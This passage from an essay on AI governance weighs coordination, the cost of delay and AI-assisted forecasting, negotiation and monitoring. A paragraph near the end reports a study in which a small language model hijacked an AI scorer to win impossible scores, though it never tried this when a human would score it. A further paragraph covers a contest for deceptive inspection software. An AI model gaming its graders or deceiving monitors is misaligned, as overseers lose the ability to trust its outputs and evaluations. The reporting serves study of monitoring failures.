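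Others fear that an institution strong enough to stop dangerous AI would also be strong enough to oppress people. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers and subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind other countries.

A race could also concentrate power, if its winner gained control of a superintelligence. Coordination doesn't always need a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots, moved along by one each day, and enforced the system themselves. Assadi thinks that agreements between many states may be more promising than a world government for this reason. An AI agreement could cover only the largest training runs, use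 inspectors from several countries and expire unless its members renew it. This argument is convincing for limits on large data centres, but much less so for a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which would require governments to monitor scientists.

Delay also has a downside, because people may die of diseases that advanced AI could have cured. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of a little over 8 billion. Even if advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.7 per cent of the people alive. Counting only people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, the threshold is about 0.07 points.

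On this calculation, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how high people estimate the risk to be. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, so no delay could reduce it by 0.7 points. The median expert put it at 3 per cent, in which case a one-year delay would have to remove about a quarter of the risk to be worthwhile. The case for delay is much stronger if future people count equally. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that a one-point reduction in existential risk would then be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A delay could still increase the danger if a less careful developer took the lead, or if AI would have prevented some other catastrophe in the meantime. These are reasons to slow the riskiest development while leaving people free to use and improve safer systems.

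### Whether AI can help people coordinate

AI might make some of these problems easier to solve. 80,000 Hours recommends work on tools for forecasting, negotiation and monitoring. It suggests that having verification tools even a few months earlier could let governments agree on safety commitments before anyone builds dangerous systems. It accepts the objection that companies will build profitable tools anyway in the case of forecasts that help financial traders, but expects less commercial interest in other kinds of forecast. It also concedes that better forecasting could make AI systems better at planning and therefore more dangerous, and prefers safer projects such as fact-checking.

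Evidence on forecasting from 2025 and 2026 is encouraging. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language model on its ForecastBench test (average error scores of 0.081 and 0.101). It projected that models would catch up about a year later. Accurate forecasts could help governments agree on near-term questions, such as when models will be able to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. They would help less with extinction risk, because nobody can check how accurate a forecaster has been at predicting extinctions.

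The results on negotiation are mixed. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran well over 100,000 negotiations between AI agents that competitors had designed. Warm agents reached agreement more often, but dominant agents took a larger share when there was a deal. A government that wanted the best terms might therefore choose an agent that made agreement less likely. In GT-HarmBench, a mediator helped, but messages and contracts made games of chicken more dangerous. Hammond and colleagues similarly warn that the selfish motives that cause a conflict also give each side a reason to use AI to win it. None of these tests involved real governments with their own interests at stake.

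Another weakness of monitoring by AI is that the system under inspection may try to deceive the monitor. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate such models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would do the scoring, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4 per cent of cases and got scores of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10, but it never tried this when told that a human would do the scoring.

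The people who build a monitor may cheat as well. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement by themselves. Assadi describes a 2015 contest that shows how hard it would be to trust one. Contestants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked legitimate but secretly gave false results. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a state could have claimed to dismantle weapons it had kept. Better AI might find such tricks more reliably, but it might also invent better ones, and governments would still have to trust the AI doing the checking.
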